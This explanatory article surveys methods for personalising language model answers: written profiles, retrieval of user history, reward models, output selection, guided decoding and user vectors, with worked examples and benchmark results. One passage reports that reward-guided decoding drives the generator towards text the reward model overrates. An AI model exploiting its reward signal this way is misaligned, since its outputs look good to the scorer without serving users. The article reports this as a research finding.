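# Personalising language models through prompts, representations and training

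## Three places to personalise a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Most people use one through an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, where the model answers their questions a few letters at a time. Personalisation means making the answer depend on who is asking. People differ in what they already know, how much they want to read and, on contested subjects, what they believe, so one default answer will suit some better than others. Personalisation methods differ mainly in where information about the user enters the system.

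Suppose Ana and Ben both ask a language model, "How does a heat pump work?" Ana wants two plain sentences. Ben repairs heating systems and wants the refrigerant cycle, with pressures and efficiency figures. If the model receives only the question, it can't tell them apart, so it favours the same style of answer for both.

### Prompts, activations and weights

A prompt is the text that a model receives. Besides the question, it usually includes instructions from the company that runs the assistant and the conversation so far, and it can include a description of the user. The model converts this text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the previous ones. These intermediate vectors, called activations, exist only while the model processes that text. How each layer computes them depends on the weights,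 which are billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed in ordinary use.

Someone who wants the model to give Ben his efficiency figures can state in the prompt that he is a heating engineer, add a vector associated with technical writing to the model's activations, or train the model further to change its weights.

Training sets the weights in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text from an enormous quantity of examples, which leaves it a poor assistant. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that has only been pretrained, is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then rambles on about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Post-training turns such a predictor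 into an assistant through practice on example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) on tasks whose results a program can check. The tastes of people like Ana and Ben influence the model mostly through the training on preferences.

### One score for everyone

That training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one a person chose. Developers hire annotators to make these choices, or collect them from users. They then train a reward model on many such pairs. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that makes it output a number instead of text. The number estimates how much people would like the response.

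To get from choices to numbers, the usual recipe borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives the better response 73%, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

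$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one.

The formula contains a prompt and two responses, and no symbol for the person choosing. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review of preference learning, spells this out as an assumption: a single reward function governs every comparison. A short calculation shows what follows for the heat pump question. Let a share $q$ of annotators prefer the short answer, as Ana does, while the rest side with Ben. If $d$ is the score of the short answer minus the score of the technical one, the average loss is

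$$-q \log \sigma(d) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-d),$$

and it reaches its minimum where $\sigma(d) = q$, that is, at $d = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. With an even split, $d$ is zero and the reward model rates the two answers as equally good. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, illustrate the problem with just this case, one group of users preferring detail and another concision. With a 70–30 split, $d$ is about 0.85, and the short answer outscores the technical one for everybody, Ben included.

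The Bradley-Terry model allows for disagreement but treats it as noise. Under the model, a difference of 0.85 means that each person picks the short answer 70% of the time, whereas in the example 70% of people always pick it and 30% never do. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that the method fits the average preference and discards informative variation between people.

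Better statistics on the same data may not recover the differences in taste that are lost in the average. An even split could come from two camps with strong, opposing tastes, or from people who hardly care and choose at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of tastes among annotators who differ, and that rankings of three or more responses are needed. Poddar and colleagues do work from pairs, but they need several from each annotator, which a pool of anonymous comparisons does not provide.

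The language model, called the policy during this training, writes answers to many prompts, and the reward model scores each answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

The score depends on the prompt $x$, so developers could personalise it by including a description of the user in $x$. If annotators compared answers for "a heating engineer asks how a heat pump works", the reward model could learn to score technical answers higher in that context. The model applies the same scoring to everyone as long as the prompts in the training data carry no information about who is judging.

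### Three families of methods

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues at Apple, 2026) sorts the existing methods into three families.

Test-time methods, the first of the three, work while the model is in use and leave it unchanged. Most alter the prompt, for example by adding a written profile of Ben, a summary of his past conversations, or the few old messages that a search finds most relevant to his new question. *HyperTrace* (2026) keeps competing guesses about the user, written in plain language, and revises how much weight it gives each as the conversation goes on.

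Other test-time methods leave the prompt alone and select among outputs. In the formulation of *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), the model writes $N$ candidate answers, a scoring function specific to user $u$ rates each one, and the system returns the winner:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i} \hat r_u(x, y_i).$$

Ben gets his technical answer if at least one of the $N$ drafts is technical and the scorer ranks it highest. When the scorer is itself a large language model, scoring each draft takes another full run of that model, which limits $N$. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) reports that a general-purpose language model judging on a user's behalf matched individual users' style no better than chance, and concludes that scoring needs a reward model trained for each user. Selecting among drafts this way leaves the main model unchanged but relies on a separately trained scorer.

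Representation-based methods, the second family, encode the user as a vector and feed it into the model's input or internal state. The idea comes from recommender systems such as YouTube's. A user embedding is a learned vector that summarises one person's behaviour. Ben's might be close to those of other people who read long technical answers to the end, even though no one has written a description of him.

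Optimisation-level methods change the training objective to account for differing preferences. Some train a separate reward for each goal, some learn a model of the user together with a personalised reward, and some make the objective depend on a preference group, a set of users whom the developers treat as having the same preferences. Wang and colleagues place their method, P-GRPO, in this family. It compares each answer's reward with the past rewards of the user's group.

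They argue for the third family by pointing to a weakness they see in the other two. Test-time methods, they write, rely on the model's existing ability to respond to a description of the user and do nothing to improve it. If post-training has made the model poor at technical exposition, telling it that Ben is an engineer will not help much. They think representation-based methods capture stable traits well but still work on a model that developers trained towards one shared objective. Both points are about what a method leaves unchanged, not how well it works. A model that has seen text for every kind of reader may already have all the ability that a good prompt needs, and very probably does for a request as ordinary as Ben's. Whether this holds for less familiar tastes and for contested opinions would need to be tested.

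### Other ways to draw the lines

Two surveys use a coarser division, into training-time and inference-time methods. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) splits training-time methods into those that keep separate parameters for each user and those that train one model to adapt to whatever information it receives about the user. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also classifies methods by mechanism: prompts, encoded vectors, model parameters, and systems of software agents. *HyperTrace* still uses the two-way split.

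The two-way split separates methods that require training from those that don't. This matters in practice because a developer who reaches a model only through a company's interface can change the prompt but not the weights. Training also has drawbacks. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that training-based personalisation needs a lot of data per user, when such data is usually scarce. It also risks fitting too closely to one person's quirks and takes far more computation than prompting or retrieval, according to the paper. The Apple taxonomy is more informative than the two-way split about where the user's preferences end up.

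Neither scheme has sharp boundaries. User-LLM compresses a person's history into embeddings and feeds them into a language model. Wang and colleagues classify it as representation-based. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models*, divide the field into input, model and objective. They classify User-LLM as prompting because they count a vector added to the input as a prompt, even though it contains no words.

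The method of Poddar and colleagues is even harder to classify. An encoder reads a few of Ben's past choices and infers a vector $z$ that stands for his hidden preferences, and the reward model computes $r(x,y,z)$ instead of the standard $r(x,y)$. This part of the method represents the user. But nobody observes $z$, so the standard loss cannot train the encoder, and the method needs a new training objective that rewards accurate prediction of each annotator's choices and keeps the inferred vectors from spreading too far. Guan and colleagues list the method under encoding, Xie and colleagues under training time, and Wang and colleagues under optimisation, and each label correctly describes part of it.

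Developers can also combine training and prompting. Xie and colleagues describe work by Balepur and colleagues in which a language model infers a written persona from a user's choices, and the developers then train a model to adapt to such personas. When that model answers Ben, it still takes a text about him as input, but training has made it better at using the text. P-GRPO also trains a model to use information about the user in the prompt. In its film recommendation experiment, the prompt states the user's age group, gender and occupation and lists the films the user has watched. Comparing prompting with training therefore often means comparing an ordinary model given a prompt with a model trained to use that prompt.

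An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while the main model stays fixed. A company can train one for each user on that user's own writing. This is not a test-time method, because the user's information is stored in the weights, but the training can use the ordinary objective of predicting the next word. A per-user adapter therefore fits none of the three Apple definitions well, though it fits easily under training in the two-way split.

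| Method | What changes | When | What the system stores for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile or history in the prompt | The input text | In use | Text: a profile, summaries, past messages |
| Output selection | Which of several drafts the user sees | In use, after training a scorer | A user-specific scoring function |
| User embedding | Vectors in the input or internal state | The system learns the vector beforehand and supplies it in use | One vector |
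| Steering vector per user | The activations | Developers fit the vector beforehand and add it in use | One vector |
| Reward model with a latent user vector | The training objective, the reward model and the policy | In training; the system infers the vector in use | A few preference pairs, or the vector inferred from them |
| Objective with preference groups | The shared weights | In training | A group label, often with a profile for the prompt |
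| Adapter per user | A small set of extra weights | In training, once per user | The adapter, under 1% of the model's size |

The form of storage shown in the last column also affects whether users can read and correct what is stored about them. Ben can read a profile that describes him as a heating engineer and correct it when he changes jobs, but he cannot do that with a vector or an adapter. Preference groups are used partly because, as Xie and colleagues note, one person's interactions are often too few to learn from, and pooling similar users gets round this.

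### What it means to represent people who disagree

Ana and Ben want the same facts about heat pumps presented differently, so a system succeeds if it gives each of them the right presentation. Politics, religion and ethics are harder because people disagree about the content of the answer. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism, each a different interpretation of what it means to represent diverse views.

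Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public regards as acceptable. A model has it if its response to a question covers all the reasonable answers. Steerable pluralism means that the model, given a question and a specified perspective, produces a response that faithfully reflects that perspective. Distributional pluralism concerns frequencies. For a population $g$, the model should give each answer about as often as the people in $g$ do:

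$$P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x, g) \approx P_{\text{people}}(y \mid x, g).$$

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply three kinds of pluralism to one invented question, whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic response sets out the case for expanding broadly, for expanding with exemptions and for keeping current access. A steerable model that is told to put access for people with limited mobility first reasons consistently from that priority. If 50% of residents favour the first option, 30% the second and 20% the third, a distributionally pluralistic model gives the three answers in the same proportions over many runs.

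Each aim can fail in a different way. Covering every view requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and a careless choice treats fringe positions as equal to the others. A model steered towards a social group may caricature it, so that its answers change without getting closer to what members of the group think. Matching a distribution reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and a good overall match can hide large errors for particular groups. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups gets the overall figure of 50% exactly right but is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group.

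Researchers disagree about where personalisation belongs in this scheme. Ziems and colleagues count it as steerable pluralism, with the individual user's values as the specified perspective. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, arguing that predicting what one user prefers does not show that a system represents the disagreement in a population. Their position is safer for judging experiments, because a method can raise average satisfaction among the users in a test without helping people whose views the test left out.

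The three aims do not correspond to the three families of methods either. Prompting can be used not only for steering but also to match a population without training. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of Demographic Pluralism, a method that prompts an unchanged model to answer from the standpoint of each demographic group in turn and then combines the answers into a predicted distribution for the whole population.

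## The case for putting preferences in the prompt

Ben can tell an assistant that he repairs heating systems, and its next answer can take this into account. Nobody has to train a model or collect dozens of his past choices first. Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani (2024) argue in *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* that adapting weights to each user or building user vectors into the model takes substantial resources and works badly for new users, because the system knows little about them. Text in the prompt works with any existing model, including closed ones. It also avoids the privacy risk that a model trained on someone's documents can memorise them.

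A text profile also still works when the model changes. In *POPI*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that a user vector is tied to one particular model and usually needs further training to work with another. Any model that reads English can use the sentence "prefers efficiency figures to analogies", and Ben can read and correct it. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that if the system sends the profile to another company's model, that company can read it too.

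Commercial assistants already personalise this way. ChatGPT lets users write custom instructions that apply to later conversations, and its memory feature stores details from earlier ones. For an experiment in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) imitated the memory feature. In their version, a language model writes one to five insights about the user after each conversation, and the whole list goes into the next prompt.

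### Written profiles

The simplest test of a written profile gives the model a list of preferences and checks whether the answer respects them. In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 945 questions, each with four preferences drawn at random from a list of 107. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each preference, and an answer passed if it scored at least 3 on all four. Adding the four preferences to the prompt raised the pass rate from 43% to 70% for Qwen3-8B and from 34% to 66% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 14% to 19% for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Profile prompting therefore depends on how well a model follows instructions, and any loss of steerability in post-training would weaken it.

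Real users seldom give a complete list of their preferences. In *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a separate language model, the optimiser, to write a description of the user from past conversations and then rewrite the new question to fit it. The optimiser first learns from examples written by GPT-5.2, then through reinforcement learning. It receives one reward if the description matches the simulated user's true persona, and another if a judge model prefers the answer to the rewritten question over the answer to the original.

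The model that answers stays fixed, so it can be a closed one. With a Llama 3 optimiser, GPT-5.2's personalisation score rose from 7.66 to 8.66 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 7.75 to 8.61. Their task-completion scores fell slightly, from 8.53 to 8.24 and from 8.36 to 8.34. A language model gave these scores and a language model also supplied the training reward, so part of the gain may reflect the biases of such judges. On a test set of real interactions, though, the improvement was at least as large, from 5.49 to 7.20.

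Ma and colleagues also tried pasting the user's history in front of the question without their trained optimiser. This raised personalisation from 5.41 to 6.94, compared with 7.20 with the optimiser. The two methods differed more in task score, which fell from 8.48 to 7.89 with the pasted history and to 8.26 with the optimiser. Most of the personalisation gain therefore came from having the history in the prompt, and training mainly reduced the loss in task score.

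### Retrieving the relevant history

Most of a long history is irrelevant to any one question. If Ben asks about a noisy compressor, his old messages about refrigerant pressures may help, but his holiday plans won't. Retrieval uses the new question to search Ben's documents and puts only the best few matches into the prompt.

The search can match keywords, compare meanings or simply return the latest items. Developers can also train it, but nobody has labelled which old documents help with which new questions. Salemi and colleagues get round this by letting the language model's output supply the signal. The retriever picks a document $d$, the model $M$ writes its answer with $d$ in the prompt, and a metric compares the answer with the text $y$ that the user really wrote. The reward is the improvement over $d_b$, the document that the untrained retriever would have picked:

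$$\text{reward}(d) = \text{Eval}\big(y, M(x,d)\big) - \text{Eval}\big(y, M(x,d_b)\big).$$

The method was tested on LaMP, a benchmark of seven personal tasks such as writing headlines and paper titles in an author's style. The best system tested improved on the unpersonalised model by an average of 15.3%, with gains ranging from 1.0% to 33.8%. For each input, it chose among six options, one of which was to retrieve nothing.

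Those results are from 2024, when models were much weaker. *HYPERHARNESS* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of supplying a user's history to current models. One of its benchmarks, PersonaMemv3, covers recommendations, preferences that change, and cases where the assistant should leave personal information out. The last column shows the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) used per question, including those used to prepare each user's memory.

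| What the model receives | Score, Qwen3.5-9B | Score, GPT-5.6-Luna | Tokens per question, GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 45.54 | 53.90 | 690 |
| As much recent history as fits | 48.56 | 55.81 | 38,010 |
| Ten records from a keyword search | 46.79 | 56.00 | 4,210 |
| A summary updated every 20 events | 44.51 | 57.79 | 22,210 |
| Ten extracted memories (Mem0) | 44.42 | 56.09 | 26,900 |
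| Records and guidance chosen by HyperHarness | 54.51 | 58.59 | 2,230 |

Every method raises the stronger model's score by between two and five points. The smaller model scores lower with the summary or the extracted memories than with no history. Tan and colleagues think a weak model loses detail each time it compresses the record. Results also vary by task. For GPT-5.6-Luna, keyword search adds almost seven points on a benchmark of shopping behaviour, but about a tenth of a point on one where the model selects solutions that suit the user.

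HyperHarness has a strong model, GPT-6 Sol, read a user's history once and write a short program for that user. The program controls when to search the history, what to search for and which records to discard, and adds advice on how to use the rest. For a test user with concentrated tastes, the program looked up preferences whenever the task was to rank recommendations. For another with scattered interests, it first checked which interest the options related to. The instructions for writing these programs improved through trial and error on 25 training users, and Tan and colleagues then applied them unchanged to 75 new users. The answering model's weights never changed. With GPT-5.6-Luna, HyperHarness's best score used about a seventeenth as many tokens as the full recent history did, which suggests that much of what a long history adds to a prompt is distraction.

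### Summaries inferred from past choices

Ana may never have put into words what she likes about an answer. She can still say which of two answers she prefers, and a system can try to infer a description of her preferences from such choices. This is difficult because the choices don't include reasons. If Ben picked the technical answer, he may have wanted the figures, the length or the neat layout.

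SynthesizeMe, a method by Ryan and colleagues, tests possible reasons for a user's preferences. A language model is given a question and two responses, guesses which one the user preferred and explains why. The system discards explanations that led to a wrong guess. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same person. The model uses these explanations to write a persona, a short description of the user. The system then runs ten more trials with the persona included to select the past choices that work best as examples. The finished prompt contains the persona and the examples.

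Ryan and colleagues measured how often a language model with this prompt predicted a user's unseen choices. To make the task hard, they kept only comparisons on which several automatic judges disagreed. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 62.0%. The imitation of ChatGPT's memory reached 57.6%. On PRISM, a dataset about values and controversial subjects, the full method made only a small gain, from 54.4% to 57.0%, although representing disagreement matters most on such questions.

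Two details weaken the argument from readability. With the 70B model, the examples alone did as well on Chatbot Arena as the examples and persona together, and the persona alone scored 53.7%, below the unpersonalised model. The persona did help with an 8B model. The personas are also only loosely accurate. PRISM users had written down what they wanted from a language model, and a judge matched the 70B model's personas to the right user's statement 56% of the time and to a random user's statement about 46% of the time. People who can read their profile may well find things to correct.

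A reward model fine-tuned on thousands of comparisons from the same dataset, with no information about individual users, reached 71.5%. When a developer has that much data, learning what a platform's users generally prefer can be more useful than inferring a persona.

SynthesizeMe predicts choices, and a good prediction is still one step away from a good answer. POPI, the method of Chen and colleagues, trains its summaries on their effect on the model that will use them. It has two parts: a summariser, which reads a few of the user's choices and writes a summary $z$, and a generator, which reads $z$ and the question $x$ and writes the answer. Let $y_c$ and $y_r$ be the responses that the user chose and rejected. The loss for a summary is

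$$\ell(z) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x, z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x, z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi(y \mid x,z)$ is the probability that the generator writes $y$ after reading the summary, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the original model's probability without it, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. This is the reward model's loss from the previous section with changes in log-probability in place of scores. It is low when the summary makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

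The first stage of training changes only the summariser. It writes eight summaries for each user, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write those with a lower loss than the others. A penalty keeps the wording close to ordinary summaries. A second, optional stage trains the generator to use the summaries better.

After the first stage alone, with Llama-3.2-3B as the generator, GPT-4o preferred the personalised response to the unpersonalised one in 81% of comparisons on film and media reviews, 64% on scientific explanations for five levels of education, and 55% on open-ended role play. With the raw history in the prompt instead, the figures were 53%, 49% and 35%, so the history made role-play answers clearly worse. The summaries for scientific explanations averaged 53 tokens, compared with 3,175 for the history. They were also specific, and one gave the preference as "child-centric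 language and simple definitions". Untrained summaries cut to a similar length did no better than long untrained ones, so brevity doesn't explain the gains.

The summaries also worked with models that were not used in training. Across eight such models, the average win rate was 80% on reviews and 71% on explanations. With strong models, however, the summaries did not always beat the raw history. On explanations, DeepSeek-R1's win rate was 79% with the raw history and 71% with the summary, while Claude Sonnet 4's was 72% and 70%. A summary gives these models much less text to process, but it can omit details they would have used.

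Training the generator as well left the win rate on explanations at 64% but raised it to 88% on reviews and 70% on role play. On AlignX, a set of forum discussions, when the system had a mixture of signals about the user, the first stage raised accuracy at ranking the user's chosen response from a baseline of 50% to 55%, and the second stage raised it to 71%. Prompting with a fixed model seems to get most of the available benefit when users differ along one simple dimension, such as level of education, and much less when their preferences are harder to describe.

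### Choosing among drafts

The other test-time branch leaves the prompt alone and works on the output. For best-of-$N$ selection, in which a user-specific scorer picks one of $N$ drafts, *Test-Time Personalization* derives an approximate formula for the quality of the winner:

$$U(N) \approx \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,c\,\sqrt{\ln N}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average quality of the drafts, $\sigma$ is the spread in their quality, $c$ is a constant, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the scorer's ratings and true quality for that user. Going from 5 drafts to 30 increases the gain over a random draft by about 45%. Extra drafts don't help if $\rho$ is zero, and they make the result worse if it is negative.

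Ordinary reward models fail here in two ways. A model trained on everybody's data tended to rank worse drafts above better ones for 46% of the questions in a paper-title writing task. Models trained on a single user's data gave scores that correlated better with draft quality on average, but for a quarter of the users in a product review task they scored every draft nearly the same. The paper instead trains each user's reward model to predict its own uncertainty along with the score. Errors count for less during training where the predicted uncertainty is high, so inconsistent examples distort the model less. With 30 drafts from Qwen3-4B, this scorer closed between 51% and 84% of the gap to perfect selection. However, the experiment used the 20 or 30 people with the longest histories in each benchmark, so it offers little to new users, for whom prompting is supposed to be most useful.

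*Rethinking Personalized Generation* uses a scorer that takes less compute and needs no separate training for each user. The generator has already processed the question, the profile and every draft, so a small network can compute a score from the generator's vectors. With at most 30 million parameters, this network chose better drafts on all nine datasets than four general reward models with seven or eight billion parameters each. When the researchers fine-tuned the best of those large models for the same job, it outperformed the small network, so training for the task evidently mattered more than size.

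### Guiding each token

Instead of waiting for finished drafts, a system can apply the reward while the model writes. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Reward-guided decoding takes the likeliest few and chooses the token $v$ with the highest value of

$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, $r_u$ is user $u$'s reward and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. PAD, an earlier method that Ma and colleagues summarise, adds user-specific rewards at this level.

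MATO, the method of Luo and colleagues, needs no reward model. It runs the same language model with and without a written preference $c_k$ and compares the probabilities:

$$\hat R_k(v) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}, c_k)}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose "refrigerant" has a 4% chance of coming next when the prompt includes a request for technical detail and a 1% chance without it. The word's reward for technicality is then $\beta \log 4$. MATO adds up these rewards as the answer grows and shifts weight towards whichever preference has the lower total, with $w_k \propto w_k^{\text{init}} e^{-\hat R_k/\tau}$, where $\hat R_k$ is the total for preference $k$ and $\tau$ controls how fast the weights move. If Ben wants an answer that is equally technical and concise, and the totals so far are 1 for technicality and 2 for concision, then with $\tau = 1$ technicality gets a weight of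 0.73 for the next token.

On the test with four preferences per question, a plain preference prompt achieved pass rates of 70% with Qwen3-8B and 66% with Llama-3.1-8B. MATO raised these to 75% and 73%, but the prompt had already produced most of the improvement. MATO's advantage was clearer when Luo and colleagues varied the stated balance between helpfulness and humour, which it followed more smoothly than plain prompts did. It takes 0.16 seconds per token, about three times as long as the fastest trained models in the comparison. Guided decoding also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which is why Ma and colleagues list PAD as unusable with closed models.

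### Accurate rewards, similar text

Researchers usually judge a personalised reward model by how often it ranks a user's chosen response above the rejected one. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a higher score leads to better text. They first measured how well language models guided by these reward models ranked the same pairs. On a dataset of preferences between summaries, the ranking of methods by reward model accuracy barely agreed with the ranking by guided model accuracy. Kendall's $\tau$ was between 0.08 and 0.31, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

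Then they compared generated text with what users had really written. The task was to title a research paper from its abstract, and ROUGE-1 measured the overlap in words with the author's own title. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Accuracy of the reward model | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | – | 45.46 |
| Guided by one reward model for all users | 85.0% | 45.96 |
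| Guided by LoRE, a personalised reward model | 65.6% | 45.97 |
| Guided by LoRE-Alt, the same model trained differently | 85.0% | 41.07 |
| Random examples of the user's choices in the prompt | – | 47.42 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | 48.90 |

A difference of almost 20 points in accuracy did not affect the quality of the titles, and one of the two most accurate models produced the worst titles, though its results varied widely between training runs. Examples in the prompt produced better titles than every reward-guided method for models with at least three billion parameters, but made the titles slightly worse at half a billion.

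One likely reason is that the reward models were trained to compare complete responses, while guided decoding uses them to score fragments. Rezk and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because GenARM, a reward model designed to score individual tokens, did no better. Another likely reason is that guided decoding leads the generator to produce text that the reward model overrates. GenARM scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones in 99.8% of cases, although the guided titles were slightly further from the authors' own.

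Matching the user's style may explain only part of the advantage of retrieved examples. A researcher's earlier titles on a related subject also contain words that are likely to recur, which raises word-overlap scores. One can test whether a model uses the user's preferences by reversing the labels on the past choices and seeing if its answers change.

Rezk and colleagues recommend testing the whole system on text that users wrote, at several model sizes, with examples in the prompt as the baseline. They tested guided decoding but not best-of-$N$, which they consider too slow. The two selection papers address the mismatch differently, by training the scorer on drafts from the generator it will be used with and grading those drafts against the user's writing. In both papers, the generator's prompt already included information about the user, so selection improved on prompting alone.

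## The case for representing users as vectors

A written profile can include only what someone has noticed about Ben and put into words. His history may hold habits that nobody has described, such as abandoning articles that open with an anecdote or giving four stars to anything with a wiring diagram. A system can compute a vector from that history without naming them.

Vectors are also small. *Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses activations of 4,096 numbers, so one vector takes about eight kilobytes, compared with 18 megabytes for one user's adapter. For a million users, vectors would take 8 gigabytes and adapters 18 terabytes. A vector takes up a few positions in the prompt or none, depending on how it enters the model. A developer can also multiply it by a number to strengthen or weaken its effect, which is hard to do precisely with a phrase like "somewhat more technical".

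### From a history to an embedding

*User-LLM* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats a person's history as a separate kind of input, much as other models treat images. Suppose the history is a list of films, each with a name, a genre and the user's rating. The system keeps a learned vector for every name, genre and rating. It joins the three vectors for each film and compresses them into one. An encoder, a small neural network separate from the language model, then reads the film vectors in order. It outputs one vector per film, which also reflects the films before it, and this short series of vectors is the user embedding.

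These vectors enter the language model through cross-attention. At each layer, the model compares its activation for the current word with every vector in the series, weights each vector by how well it matches, and adds the weighted sum to the activation:

$$O_i \leftarrow O_i + \text{CrossAttn}(O_i, E_u, E_u),$$

where $O_i$ stands for the activations at layer $i$ and $E_u$ for the user's vectors. When the question is about a thriller, the thrillers in the history can get most of the weight.

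Training has two stages. The encoder first learns to predict the next item in many people's histories, which requires no labels. The developers then connect it to the language model and train the combination on a task such as writing a review in the user's name. At this stage they can train everything, or freeze the language model and train only the encoder and the connecting layers.

Ning and colleagues compared User-LLM with the same language model fine-tuned on user histories as text. Both received a user's last 50 events. Recall@5 is how often the right item was among the model's top five guesses, and ROUGE measures word overlap between the generated review and the user's real one.

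| Task | Measure | History as text | User-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens: next film | Recall@5 | 0.140 | 0.154 |
| MovieLens: favourite genre | Accuracy | 0.787 | 0.787 |
| Google: next place | Recall@5 | 0.057 | 0.052 |
| Google: favourite category | Accuracy | 0.741 | 0.862 |
| Google: write a review | ROUGE | 10.20 | 11.72 |
| Amazon: next film or show | Recall@5 | 0.042 | 0.047 |
| Amazon: favourite category | Accuracy | 0.885 | 0.890 |
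| Amazon: write a review | ROUGE | 22.82 | 26.38 |

One Amazon user reviewed an aerobics video with the words "Save Your Money." User-LLM produced "Terrible Waste of Time", while the unpersonalised model produced "Aerobic Workout".

Vectors save more computation as the user's history gets longer. A history of 200 films takes 2,500 tokens as text, but User-LLM gives the language model only 32 vectors. Ning and colleagues report a 78-fold reduction in computation, which is the ratio of those two numbers and leaves out the small amount of computation the encoder needs.

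Freezing the language model made little difference on some tasks. For Google reviews, the ROUGE score was 11.72 with everything trained and 11.76 with the model frozen, but for Amazon reviews, freezing the model lowered the score from 26.38 to 24.30. Freezing the encoder as well, so that only the connecting layers were trained, lowered the scores to 9.61 for Google and 19.04 for Amazon. Evidently, the encoder has to be trained to produce vectors that the language model can use.

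Text and vectors also worked well together. Adding the ten latest events as text raised Recall@5 from 0.154 to 0.173 on MovieLens and from 0.052 to 0.061 on Google, where it removed the deficit. The text gives the model the names of recent items, while the vectors summarise the longer history.

These tasks mostly test how well an embedding preserves a record of behaviour. A user's "favourite" genre, for instance, was the most frequent one in their history. The language model, PaLM 2 XXS, was also very small, and a stronger model might extract more information from the text.

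Other methods place the vectors in the input as a soft prompt, where they take the positions of word vectors but correspond to no words. In Ning and colleagues' comparison, cross-attention usually did better than a soft prompt, most clearly on Google reviews, where the soft prompt scored 9.06. However, soft prompts leave the language model's structure unchanged, and newer versions adapt to the question. *Latent Personal Memory* (Das, Amballa and colleagues, 2026) stores a user's history as a small table of vectors. A network shared by all users builds a soft prompt from this table for each question, while the main model stays frozen. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, this method matched the accuracy of adapters while training 120 times fewer parameters.

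*Beyond Retrieval* (2026) combines a stored user vector with information about the question and the timing of past events. It reports better results than prompting and adapters on six LaMP tasks, with 130 times fewer parameters per user than OPPU, which trains an adapter for each person. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) adds a second vector that represents how the user differs from other people, so the model doesn't have to infer those differences.

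### Deriving a steering vector

A user embedding comes from outside the language model, so training has to connect the two, whereas a steering vector needs no such training because it comes from the model's own activations.

To make one, a developer runs two sets of texts through the model, one with a trait and one without, and records the activations at a chosen layer. Subtracting one average from the other gives the direction $v$. When the model writes an answer, the system adds a multiple of $v$ to the activation $h$ at that layer:

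$$v = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

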